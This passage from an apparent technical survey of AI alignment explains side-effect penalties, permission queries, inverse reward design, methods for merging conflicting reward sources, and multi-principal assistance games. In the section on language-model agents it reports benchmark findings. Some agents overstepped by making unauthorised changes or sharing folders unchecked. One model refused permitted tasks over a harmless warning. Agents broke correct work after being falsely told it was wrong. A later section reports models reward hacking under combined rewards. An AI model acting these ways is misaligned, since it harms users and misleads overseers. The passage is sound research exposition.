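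In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. It can walk across a clean carpet, or go through a closed door, with or without moving a box out of the way. To find out which features matter, it first plans as if it were allowed to change everything it is unsure about. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The robot then treats the carpet as off limits and plans again, which makes the door and a box relevant too. It repeats this until no new features appear. This takes five plans instead of the sixteen that four relevant features would otherwise require. A third box and another door appear in no plan, so the robot never asks about them.

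The robot may be allowed to ask about only k features, all at once. Let u(q, C) be the value of its best safe plan after it has asked about the features in q, if C is the set of features that the person would allow it to change. The robot picks the q that minimises

max [ u(q*, C) − u(q, C) ]

where the maximum is over every set C and every other question q* of the same size. This is the minimax-regret question: in the worst case, the robot loses as little as possible by not having asked something else.

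Suppose the robot already knows a safe route that takes 10 steps. Crossing the carpet takes 3 steps, going through the door and moving the box takes 5, and going through the door and around the box takes 7. The robot may ask about two features.

| It asks about | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| carpet and door | it may change only the door and the box, and takes 7 steps instead of 5 | 2 |
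| carpet and box | it may change only the door and the box, and takes 10 steps instead of 5 | 5 |
| door and box | it may change only the carpet, and takes 10 steps instead of 3 | 7 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. An assistant in an assistance game would weigh each possible answer by its probability. This robot doesn't need probabilities, but without them it may ask about a carpet that its owner would almost certainly protect.

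Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and its computing time grew much more slowly as the number of carpets the robot could ask about increased. A greedy method, which adds features to the question as it goes, was often as good when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four and all ten mattered. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well. The trials scored questions by worst-case regret, which the algorithm is designed to minimise, so they mainly measure how much the simpler methods lose. In further tests with random answers, the algorithm also beat the greedy method on average, except when the simulated user allowed almost everything or almost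 nothing.

Permissions can also be conditional. Zhang and colleagues consider doors that the robot may open if it shuts them before it finishes. Such a condition handles the open front door without a baseline, because a person has said which changes the robot must undo.

If the robot approximates when choosing a question, it may ask a less useful one, but it remains safe because it still changes only what it has permission to change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 follow-up, covers robots that start without knowing a safe route. The robot aims to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

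The method depends on the list of features and the quality of the answers. Someone must first describe the world in terms of carpets, boxes and doors, and a person who says the robot may leave a door open may not have considered that the cat could get out.

### Other people's options

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all protect what the agent itself could do later. This is usually a fair proxy for what people could do, but it fails when the agent and the people need the same thing. For example, a robot that takes the only key to a workshop keeps all of its own options while preventing everyone else from getting in.

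Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. At every step it receives α₁ r₁, its own reward times a weight. If its task ends in state s′, it also receives

γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

V is a value function that someone who comes later might have, and P(V) is its probability. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's. If α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

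The sum is only one way to take other people into account. In one test, several agents each enter from a different place to play with a doll, and the first agent has to decide where to leave it.

| Version | What replaces the sum | Where the doll ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | nothing | close to most of the others |
| Worst case | min V(s′) | where the longest walk is as short as possible |
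| No negative change | Σ P(V) min( V(s′), V(s₀) ) | where it was |

In the last version, s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, and gains nothing by leaving them better off. Moving the doll would have hurt one of the six, so the agent didn't move it. Of the three versions, this is the closest to an ordinary side-effect penalty.

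The agent can also give each person a separate weight, or count only the person who ends up worst off. Separate weights can have odd results. Suppose two agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden owned by a third agent, who loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the owner a weight of 0, it walks through the garden, and if the weight is 1, it walks around. If the weight is 10, it counts the other agent's walk through the garden as a loss of 200, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence that forces the other agent to take the long way too.

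In the main experiment, two agents in a grid world inspired by Minecraft each had to fetch wood and a hammer and build a box in a factory with a single key. When both acted at the same time, a selfish first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second was stuck and scored −123. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second gains 90, so it does this once α₂ exceeds 1/90, about 0.011. If α₂ is above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first. It then loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so the total score doesn't improve. When the agents took turns instead, a very considerate agent even carried extra materials to the factory for the next one, which could have fetched them with no more effort.

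In these tests, a little consideration for others therefore achieved most of the benefit, and adding more helped only slightly. Both results depend on the agent knowing what the others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume a realistic distribution over value functions and don't say how to get one, though watching people or asking them would be a natural start. They also note that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. An agent that expects a bad score for what it leaves behind may put off finishing indefinitely. They prove that this won't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, rewards are undiscounted and the agent can always finish. With a negative coefficient, the same program would act to make others worse off.

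### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models now send emails, move meetings and edit files, so there are many things they could disrupt by accident. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often they make unauthorised changes. Eleven models carried out 201 office tasks each, and a program compared every change they made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. The scoring uses the rule that Zhang and colleagues built into their robot, which counts any change made without permission as damage. For example, an agent might reply to a customer's email, as asked, but also comment on a linked internal ticket, or it might cancel a whole series of meetings instead of one.

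The models achieved the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and had little relation to how often a model completed its task. Among runs that achieved the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email from Alice when there are two, which automatically count as achieved. Without them, it drops to 4.1 per cent.

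The ambiguous requests are the most relevant to assistance games, because the right response is to ask. The models had instructions to ask, but in 38.8 per cent of these runs they acted without asking. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item to be changed belonged to a series or thread, or had linked records in another program.

Tests in other settings have found similar behaviour. In *ClawsBench* (2026), office agents shared entire online folders without looking at what was in them. The opposite failure also occurred in that benchmark, when GPT-5.4 refused 39 task runs because of a harmless authentication warning. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents were told that correct work was wrong, and they sometimes broke it by changing it. This happened more often when they had just finished the work than when saved evidence supported it.

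Even reading can have the side effect of removing options. In the puzzles in *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), an agent may look at records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon's head that may have been left behind. An agent that leaves a certain photo unread can go back and load the head onto the van, and succeeds every time. If the agent looks at the photo, there is a 70 per cent chance that it sees the head still in the hall and can no longer load it. Across 30 such puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56 per cent of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 per cent, although all three understood the rule. When a general reminder under every record said that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rates fell to 1, 6 and 3 per cent, and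 the models still read the records they needed. This suggests that they could work out which options they were about to lose, but often didn't do so without a reminder.

A penalty for lost options would make an agent check at every step whether its action removes options, but hardly anyone has tried one on a language model. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that attainable utility preservation (AUP) worked with a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a simulated environment more complicated than the small grids used earlier. The closest thing to a test on language-model agents is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). It keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several smaller models, each of which checks for one kind of problem. The penalty grows as an action's scores get further from those of a cautious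 default action.

Their method also chooses λ automatically. After each step,

λ_new = λ + η (ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α and η both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles where about one step in ten goes wrong. In a text adventure game with moral choices, the method roughly halved the agent's ethical violations without lowering its score. But somebody has to recognise each violation soon after it happens, which is hardest for the side effects that nobody thought of. The method also controls an average, and an average is little comfort if a single deleted archive can't be recovered. And since the overseers score actions for honesty or fairness, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent protects options, its own or anyone else's.

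Permission queries may be easier to transfer to office agents. These agents work with messages, events and files that are already separate and named, so ordinary software can check each change against a list before it goes through. The benchmark's results suggest that this check should be outside the model, because the models often guessed after being told to ask.

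## Combining reward functions that disagree

A side-effect penalty guards against what a designer left out, but the robot still treats the specified reward as if it were correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats that reward as one more piece of evidence about what the designer wants. A designer typically writes a reward function, watches how the robot behaves in a few test environments, and adjusts the function until the behaviour looks right. The final version is good evidence about what she wants in those environments, but may be no evidence about what she wants elsewhere.

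### What a specified reward is evidence of

Inverse reward design applies the Boltzmann formula to the act of writing a reward. If θ is what the designer really wants and M is the environment she had in mind, the probability that she specifies θ_spec is

P(θ_spec | θ, M) = exp(β θ · φ_spec) / Σ exp(β θ · φ′)

Here φ_spec is the average total of each feature when a robot pursues θ_spec in M, so θ · φ_spec is the true value of that behaviour to her. The sum runs over all the rewards she could have written, each with its own totals φ′. Bayes' rule then turns this probability into a belief about θ. Computing the sum requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling rewards at random or by treating the robot's behaviour in M as demonstrations and running ordinary IRL.

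Suppose Alice is programming a robot to reach a target, and every step costs 1. On her test map, a dirt path takes 6 steps and a shortcut takes 4, of which 3 cross grass. To Alice, each grass square costs either 2 extra or nothing extra, with equal probability. She can write a reward that penalises grass or one that ignores it. With the penalty, the robot takes the dirt path, which is worth −6. Without it, the robot takes the shortcut, which is worth −10 if she minds it crossing grass and −4 if she doesn't. At β = 1, she writes the penalty with probability 0.98 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that finds the penalty in its reward can be 89 per cent sure that she minds.

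Alice's map had no lava, so her reward leaves it out. She could have written either of two rewards, and the routes each would produce on that map don't depend on what she thinks of lava. Her choice between them is therefore no evidence of that, so the robot should keep its prior belief about lava rather than take her reward literally and treat lava as harmless.

Being uncertain about lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot now has to choose between a dirt path of 8 steps and a shortcut of 5 steps with one square of lava. It sees a 10 per cent chance that lava costs 20 and a 90 per cent chance that it costs nothing. The shortcut is worth −7 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of rewards θᵢ from its belief and pick the path ξ with the best worst case:

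max over ξ of min over i of θᵢ · φ(ξ)

The shortcut's worst case is −25 and the dirt path's is −8, so this robot stays on the dirt. Worst cases depend on where each feature's zero is set, which is arbitrary, so the planner also needs a reference point. Of the three reference points tested, the average features of the behaviour in training worked best.

"Inverse Reward Design" reports simulations in which the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took their reward function literally, even when they received 50 raw sensor readings for each square instead of a terrain label. All the robots did worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets labelled the squares first, because it could mistake lava for a target. In another version, two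 sensors agreed about every square in training, but in testing one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor explained Alice's choice equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also fails if no reward function in the prior is close to the true one.

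### When more sources help

A designer can also write a separate reward for each test environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combine such rewards by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(θ | θ₁, …, θ_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ_N | θ, M_N)

This is correct if the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, people who designed one reward at a time took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and the robot lost 69.8 per cent less reward in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid study, participants saw the desired path and had to find a reward that produced it, so the study tested how hard it is to tune a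 reward when the designer already knows what she wants.

Different kinds of evidence can also complement each other when each excludes rewards the other allows, as in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For example, a kitchen robot may not know whether its owner prefers cake or toast, or whether she minds noise in the morning, which makes four possible rewards. Her orders reveal which food she prefers and her complaints reveal whether she minds noise, so either source alone leaves two possible rewards and both together leave one.

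*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) found that combining types of feedback often helps. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops to get a single reward estimate. On a grid with a cliff, training on this estimate scored 100, as good as training on the true reward, while averaging separately learned rewards scored 55.

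The theorem assumes that the robot has the right model of every source. If the owner is too polite to complain and the robot doesn't allow for that, the same reasoning makes the robot certain that she doesn't mind noise.

### Why multiplying fails when sources conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to handle two sources that contradict each other. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say so only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Learning from her words alone gives high confidence that she wants toast, while learning from her behaviour alone gives high confidence that she wants cake, so at least one of these conclusions must be wrong.

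Suppose she really wants toast. Her statement favours toast by 99 to 1. The robot assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that her favourite dish is worth 1 more to her than the other, so every cake she eats multiplies the odds in favour of cake by e, or about 2.7. After ten cakes, those odds are 22,000 to 1. Her statement reduces them to about 222 to 1, so the robot is 99.6 per cent sure that she wants cake. But the same temptation led her to eat all ten cakes, and the model leaves it out, so the robot has counted one error ten times.

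Multiplication can also favour something that neither source supports. Suppose pasta is a third possibility and all three dishes are equally likely at first.

| Belief | Toast | Cake | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| From what she says | 95% | 0.01% | 4.99% |
| From what she eats | 0.01% | 95% | 4.99% |
| Average of the two | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Product, rescaled | 3.5% | 3.5% | 93% |

The robot ends up 93 per cent sure that she wants pasta, because it is the only dish that neither source almost rules out. Logarithmic pooling, a milder form of multiplication that takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, still gives pasta 72 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends logarithmic pooling because it gives low probabilities a lot of weight, and notes that it typically beats averaging on real forecasts. That weighting helps when a forecaster has good reason to consider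 something almost impossible, but here at least one of the 0.01 per cent figures comes from a faulty model.

A faulty source of feedback does more damage the more strongly it constrains the answer. Baur and colleagues tested this by making simulated people noisier or less consistent than the robot assumed. When the robot learned from all four types of feedback together, it kept at least 90 per cent of its performance if the comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, but only 38 to 50 per cent if the demonstrations were. On these grids, it had received one demonstration and 384 other pieces of feedback.

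### Why adding needs a weight nobody knows

Another option is to add the two rewards, as in θ₁ + αθ₂, which is how RLSP merges its inferred reward with the specified one. But the scale of each reward is arbitrary, so weighting them equally isn't a neutral choice. If one source gives toast a reward of 1 and the other gives cake a reward of 10, an equally weighted sum favours cake. Dividing the second reward by 20 leaves its optimal behaviour the same but makes the sum favour toast.

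The sum is also a single reward, so the robot has no uncertainty left that would lead it to ask. Maximising the sum can even lead the robot to choose something that both sources would reject. Suppose one reward depends only on how cheap a flight is and the other only on how fast it is, and the cheapest and fastest tickets are both refundable. A third ticket is almost as cheap and almost as fast, but not refundable. It has the highest sum, even though either reward alone would have led to a refundable ticket. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to prove that this can happen.

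Recent work on language models shows that the same weights can produce very different results in models of different sizes. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for something easier, such as a short or negative answer. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 62 per cent of new problems within four attempts, nearly as many as with the correctness reward alone. With the same weights, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 4 per cent and gave negative answers almost every time.

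This happens partly because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If none of the answers is correct, the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, and after the division a bonus of 0.1 counts as much as a bonus of 1 would have. A fixed weighting can also give different kinds of answers the same score, a problem that *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines. With equal weights, for example, a long correct answer scores the same as a short wrong one.

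Li and colleagues give the second reward only for correct answers. When that reward was for brevity, the larger model solved 58 per cent of the problems, compared with 22 per cent when the two rewards were added with equal weight. It solved 63 per cent when trained for correctness alone, but Li and colleagues' method made its answers 44 per cent shorter. The method works because correctness clearly matters more than brevity, whereas nobody knows whether Alice's words or her habits should come first.

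### Four requirements for a merged belief

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a robot in Alice's position to become less certain, and to have a belief that is useful for acting, asking questions and keeping options open. They set four requirements, or desiderata:

- **Mixed weights.** Each source may be wrong about different features. The belief should therefore include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
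- **Intermediate trade-offs.** The belief should include compromises between the sources. Suppose flights cost $1, $2, $6 or $9 and take 9, 5, 2 or 1 hours. If one source weights time nine times as heavily as money and the other does the reverse, they favour the $9 and $1 flights. Some trade-off in between favours each of the other two, so the assistant should ask before it books.
- **Informativeness.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the merged belief should too. If both would have a robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't need to ask about soap.
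- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally likely under the belief, so that neither crowds out the other.

Mixed weights and informativeness conflict. The more a robot trusts what its sources agree on, the less it is protected if both are wrong.

### Mixing behaviours instead of numbers

The method they propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviours that the two rewards produce. To draw one reward from the merged belief, it takes three steps:

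1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, in which the agent pursues θ₁ with probability b and θ₂ otherwise.
3. Run IRL on the whole set as if one person with one reward had produced it, and keep the resulting θ.

Repeating this gives a sample of rewards. MIRD's form of IRL finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average features as the simulated set, so those averages always lie between those of the two original behaviours. If both original behaviours use the same amount of soap, so does the behaviour produced by every reward in the sample. Pursuing any of these rewards is therefore never worse, by the true reward, than pursuing the worse of the two original rewards. Both results assume that the agent plans with the same degree of noise as the IRL model.

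A variant, MIRD-IF, treats features independently. In step 2, it picks from all the mixed-weight rewards instead of only the two original ones. If five features differ, there are 32 rewards to pick from.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods that work directly on the weights.

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps shared behaviour | Balance |
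|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | no | no | if the two behaviours are identical | no |
| Normal distribution around the average reward | yes | yes | no | no |
| Random averages of the two rewards | no | no | if the two behaviours are identical | roughly |
| Mixed-weight rewards, all equally likely | yes | no | if all mixed-weight rewards lead to it | yes |
| Random averages of mixed-weight rewards | yes | yes | if all mixed-weight rewards lead to it | roughly |
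| MIRD | no | no | for each feature separately | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | if all mixed-weight rewards lead to it | yes |

### Keep the flour or make the dough

The methods were tested in a small simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step can be undone. The agent used a version of attainable utility preservation that penalizes only lost abilities, with the penalty averaged over the merged belief. The penalty affects only the choice of the next action, so the agent can start a plan and stop just before a step that would close off something valuable.

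In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake and 0 for toast, the second gave 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The agent using MIRD made dough, since each reward would lead to cake or toast and both need dough. The agent using MIRD-IF kept the flour because MIRD-IF also allowed for a reward that took the 0 for cake from the second reward and the 0 for toast from the first, which would make pasta the only dish worth making.

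The paper counts keeping the flour as a success for mixed weights and making the dough as a success for informativeness, so no method could pass both tests. The better choice depends on how the sources went wrong. Keeping the flour wastes time if one source is right, but making the dough rules out pasta, which Alice may want if each source has overlooked something different.

Other tests showed weaknesses in the simpler methods. In one, the kitchen already contained a cake, and RLSP inferred from this a reward of about 0.1 for cakes. The specified reward was 1. The agent made another cake under every method except the normal distribution. That distribution had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gave a 22 per cent chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent kept the option of not making one.

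In the balance test, toast was worth 1 point to one source and cake was worth between 0.01 and 0.7 to the other. The weighted sum always led to toast. With cake at 0.1, a random average of the two rewards favours cake only if the cake source gets more than 10/11 of the weight, which happens in about 20 per cent of draws from the paper's distribution. MIRD is less sensitive to scale, because a simulated trajectory that ends in cake looks the same however many points the cake earned. Both versions of MIRD were the least likely to neglect cake in favour of toast, but they sometimes did nothing, because IRL had wrongly inferred that Alice disliked dough.

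These tests are tiny, with only five random seeds each, and the agent could not ask questions. MIRD also needs a full run of IRL for every reward it samples, which would be slow in a realistic environment.

### Reward models and judges that disagree

Developers of language models face a similar problem when several reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer, score the same answer differently. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of merging the scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

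merged score = −β log E[ exp(−r / β) ]

The average is over the models' scores r. Here β sets how cautious the result is. Suppose eight models score an answer 1 and two score it −1. When β is very large, the merged score is the mean, 0.6. At β = 1 it is 0.18, and as β approaches zero it falls to the minimum, −1. Taking the minimum is the worst-case rule that kept the robot out of the lava. The third method subtracts the scores' variance, divided by 2β, from their mean. This is exact for normally distributed scores but can be far too pessimistic otherwise. At β = 0.1 it gives −2.6 in this example, lower than any of the models' scores.

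All these rules depend on the models disagreeing when one of them is wrong. If all ten have learned to prefer long answers, they will agree on a bad one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains an agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the specified one, but somebody has to choose that correlation.

Ignoring the cases where sources conflict can work better than averaging the sources. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a model to answer medical questions, with other language models as judges. The model scored 0.296 on a benchmark when trained with one judge, 0.338 with another, and 0.307 with the average of their ratings. It scored 0.347 when the training ignored the roughly 5 per cent of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. The best version, which used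 a different pair of judges and also gave more weight to confident ratings, scored 0.364, but that result is less convincing because one of those judges also graded the benchmark.

### One person's wants or two people's

All these methods assume that when sources disagree, at least one is mistaken. Alice's words and her eating habits are both evidence about what one person wants, and a good question might settle the matter. But the same two reward functions could come from Alice, who wants toast, and her flatmate Bob, who wants cake, and then both can be correct. A robot that makes the dough and waits to learn which reward function is the true one will never find out. A weighted sum makes more sense here than it did for conflicting evidence, because the weights now express how much each person's wishes should count. That is a question of fairness, which the robot can't settle by observing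 Alice or Bob further.

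## Serving several people with different preferences

A robot that serves both Alice, who wants toast, and Bob, who wants cake, is playing a multi-principal assistance game. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) introduced this model in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed it later that year in a second paper with the same main title. The game has one robot and N principals. Each person h has her own reward function R_h, which the robot can't see. The robot tries to maximise

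W(R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

where W, the social welfare function, turns everyone's rewards into a single number.

In the original assistance game, the person and the robot earn the same reward, so she has no reason to mislead it. Here the robot maximises W, while each person wants to maximise her own reward. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a person may gain by misleading the robot about what she wants.

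### The sum or the minimum

The two best-known choices for W are the sum of everyone's rewards and the smallest of them. They can disagree even about dinner.

| Dinner | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Pasta | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Cake | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the sum of the two people's utilities makes toast, which leaves Bob with almost nothing. If it maximises the lower of the two utilities instead, it makes pasta. It can do better than pasta by flipping a coin between toast and cake, which is worth 5 on average to each person, although one of them will still get a bad dinner.

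Both rules require numbers that mean the same thing for Alice as for Bob. If all of Bob's numbers were five times as large, the sum rule would pick cake and the minimum rule would pick toast. The AI can't tell which scale is right by watching Bob. If he picks his favourite more consistently than Alice picks hers, he may care more or may make fewer mistakes.

Using only people's rankings would avoid comparisons between people. But Arrow's theorem (1951) shows that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking if it must also respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and have no dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to allow comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons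 of What?* (2023) finds such comparisons unnecessary for social choice in a narrow sense but not in a broader one.

In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues put people's rewards on a common scale by assuming that each person's rewards add up to the same total, as they do in the table. This gives people an equal say, but it also means that someone who hardly cares what is for dinner counts as much as someone who hasn't eaten all day.

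### Gibbard's theorem

Even if everyone agrees that the robot should maximize the sum of their rewards, it has to learn those rewards from people who know how it will use that information. Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may have any preferences at all, every procedure for making a group decision has at least one of three properties: one person can dictate the outcome, only two outcomes are possible, or somebody's best action depends on what the others do. In the last case, people have a reason to act strategically.

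The following example, adapted to food from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, shows how this happens. Fifteen people rank four dishes, and a voting rule called the Borda count gives a dish 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each last.

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | cake, toast, pasta, soup |
| 6 | toast, cake, soup, pasta |
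| 1 | pasta, toast, cake, soup |

Cake wins with 52 points to toast's 51. The last voter prefers toast to cake. If she instead submits the ranking toast, pasta, soup, cake, toast gets 52 points and cake 51.

Letting the procedure use chance helps only a little. Gibbard showed in 1978 that if nobody needs to consider what the others will do, the procedure must be a lottery over procedures of two kinds: those in which one person chooses from a fixed menu, and those with only two possible outcomes. Drawing a name at random and choosing whatever that person likes is one example.

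Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot that watches one demonstration from each person and then acts, so that a demonstration works like a ballot. The two usual ways around the theorem don't suit this setting. One is to restrict what people can want. If flatmates are choosing a room temperature and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal, the robot can pick the median ideal. Someone who wants the room warmer than the median can't raise the temperature by exaggerating their preference. But rewards for realistic tasks rarely have such a simple shape. The other way is to charge people for their influence, but the game includes no payments.

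### Misleading a robot by exaggerating

Suppose the robot pools everybody's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy IRL, which matches their average feature totals. The robot will therefore do roughly the average of what it saw, and each person can work out how to pull that average towards what she wants. If φᵢ* stands for the feature totals of the behaviour that is best for person i, she should give the demonstration τᵢ that minimises

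‖ φ(τᵢ) − ( N φᵢ* − Σ φ(τⱼ) ) ‖²

where the sum runs over the other people's demonstrations.

For example, suppose a robot learns how to divide 10 hours of housework between the kitchen and the garden by averaging two people's demonstrations. Alice demonstrates 2 hours in the kitchen. Bob wants the robot to spend 6 hours there, but if he demonstrates 6, it will spend only 4. His best choice is to demonstrate 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 hours, so that the robot spends 6. If Alice had demonstrated no time in the kitchen, Bob would have needed to demonstrate 12 hours. The most he can demonstrate is 10, so the robot would spend 5.

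Some voting rules have a practical defence against manipulation, because working out a good lie can be NP-hard. Fickinger and colleagues show that this robot has no such defence, because finding the liar's best demonstration is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The liar still needs to know what the others demonstrated, and voters often lack that kind of information. She also has to exaggerate more in a larger group, since in a group of N people she must change her own demonstration by N hours to shift the average by one hour.

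In the first paper's test, two simulated people each demonstrated a 40-step path on a 5 × 6 grid with three features. The second person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person valued only the first feature, which the second person also liked, the second person did best by being honest. When the first person valued only the third feature, the solver's path for the second person was one she would never have taken alone.

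### Making lies expensive

People may still be honest if a false demonstration hurts them. Somebody who cooks her own lunch while the robot watches has to eat it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suppose that person i chooses her demonstration to maximise

β Rᵢ(her demonstration) + E[ Rᵢ(what the robot then does) ]

Here β is the importance of a person's own actions relative to the robot's, not the β in the Boltzmann formula. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, any demonstration that isn't her best loses her at least 1, or at least β after weighting. The robot's response can gain her at most M. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore her best strategy, whatever the others do and however the robot combines the demonstrations. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which covers only preferences about the group's decision, because part of her reward here comes from her own actions.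 Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements collegial.

The published condition needs a correction for longer tasks. M is the most that a single step can be worth, so the argument works for a robot that takes one step. If the robot acts for T steps, lying can gain up to T × M, so β has to exceed T × M rather than M.

When rewards aren't whole numbers, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between someone's best option and another. A person who values pasta at 10 and toast at 9.9 loses only 0.1 by pretending to prefer toast, so β would have to be above 100.

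Smaller values of β also help. Suppose three people vote on three dishes, and each person's rewards add up to 1. The dish with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. Pasta, toast and cake are worth 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 to Alice, and one of the others votes for toast and the other for cake. If Alice votes for pasta, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for toast, she gets 0.40, so she lies. Now suppose that voting for a dish means eating a portion of it, which matters as much to her as the result (β = 1). Voting for pasta is then worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 to her, and voting for toast is worth 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so she votes for pasta. The share of possible rewards for which a voter could ever gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

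The remaining lies are votes for a second choice, cast to keep out something worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Dowding and van Hees that this kind of strategic voting is not troubling, because the voter does prefer the compromise to what would otherwise win.

In the grid world, the strategic person became honest once β was above about 100, and the two people's total reward then rose significantly. That threshold can't be compared with M, because the solver weighed the strategic person's own reward against the squared distance in the formula above, not against the reward she would get from the robot.

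### Sharing the controls

The first paper turns the idea into a bandit game, like the one in which Chan and colleagues had a robot help someone who was still learning what she liked. Unlike her, the people in this game already know what every option is worth to them. In each round, the robot either picks an option itself or lets one of the people control it, and that person gets a reward the robot can't see.

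In one version, each person controls the robot for T turns. The robot treats her most frequent choice as her vote, then carries out the winning option once. To vote for anything other than her favourite, she has to avoid her favourite on at least half her turns. Honesty is therefore best if T is greater than 2C/ε, where C is the most an option can be worth and ε is the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and her next-best option. With C = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, more than ten turns each are enough.

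But honest votes don't reveal good compromises. Suppose toast, pasta and cake are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Alice, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Bob. Pasta has the highest total, 0.8, but Alice always picks toast and Bob always picks cake. A robot serving one perfectly rational person can copy her choice and lose nothing, but however long it watches Alice and Bob, it can still lose 0.2 at every dinner it makes afterwards.

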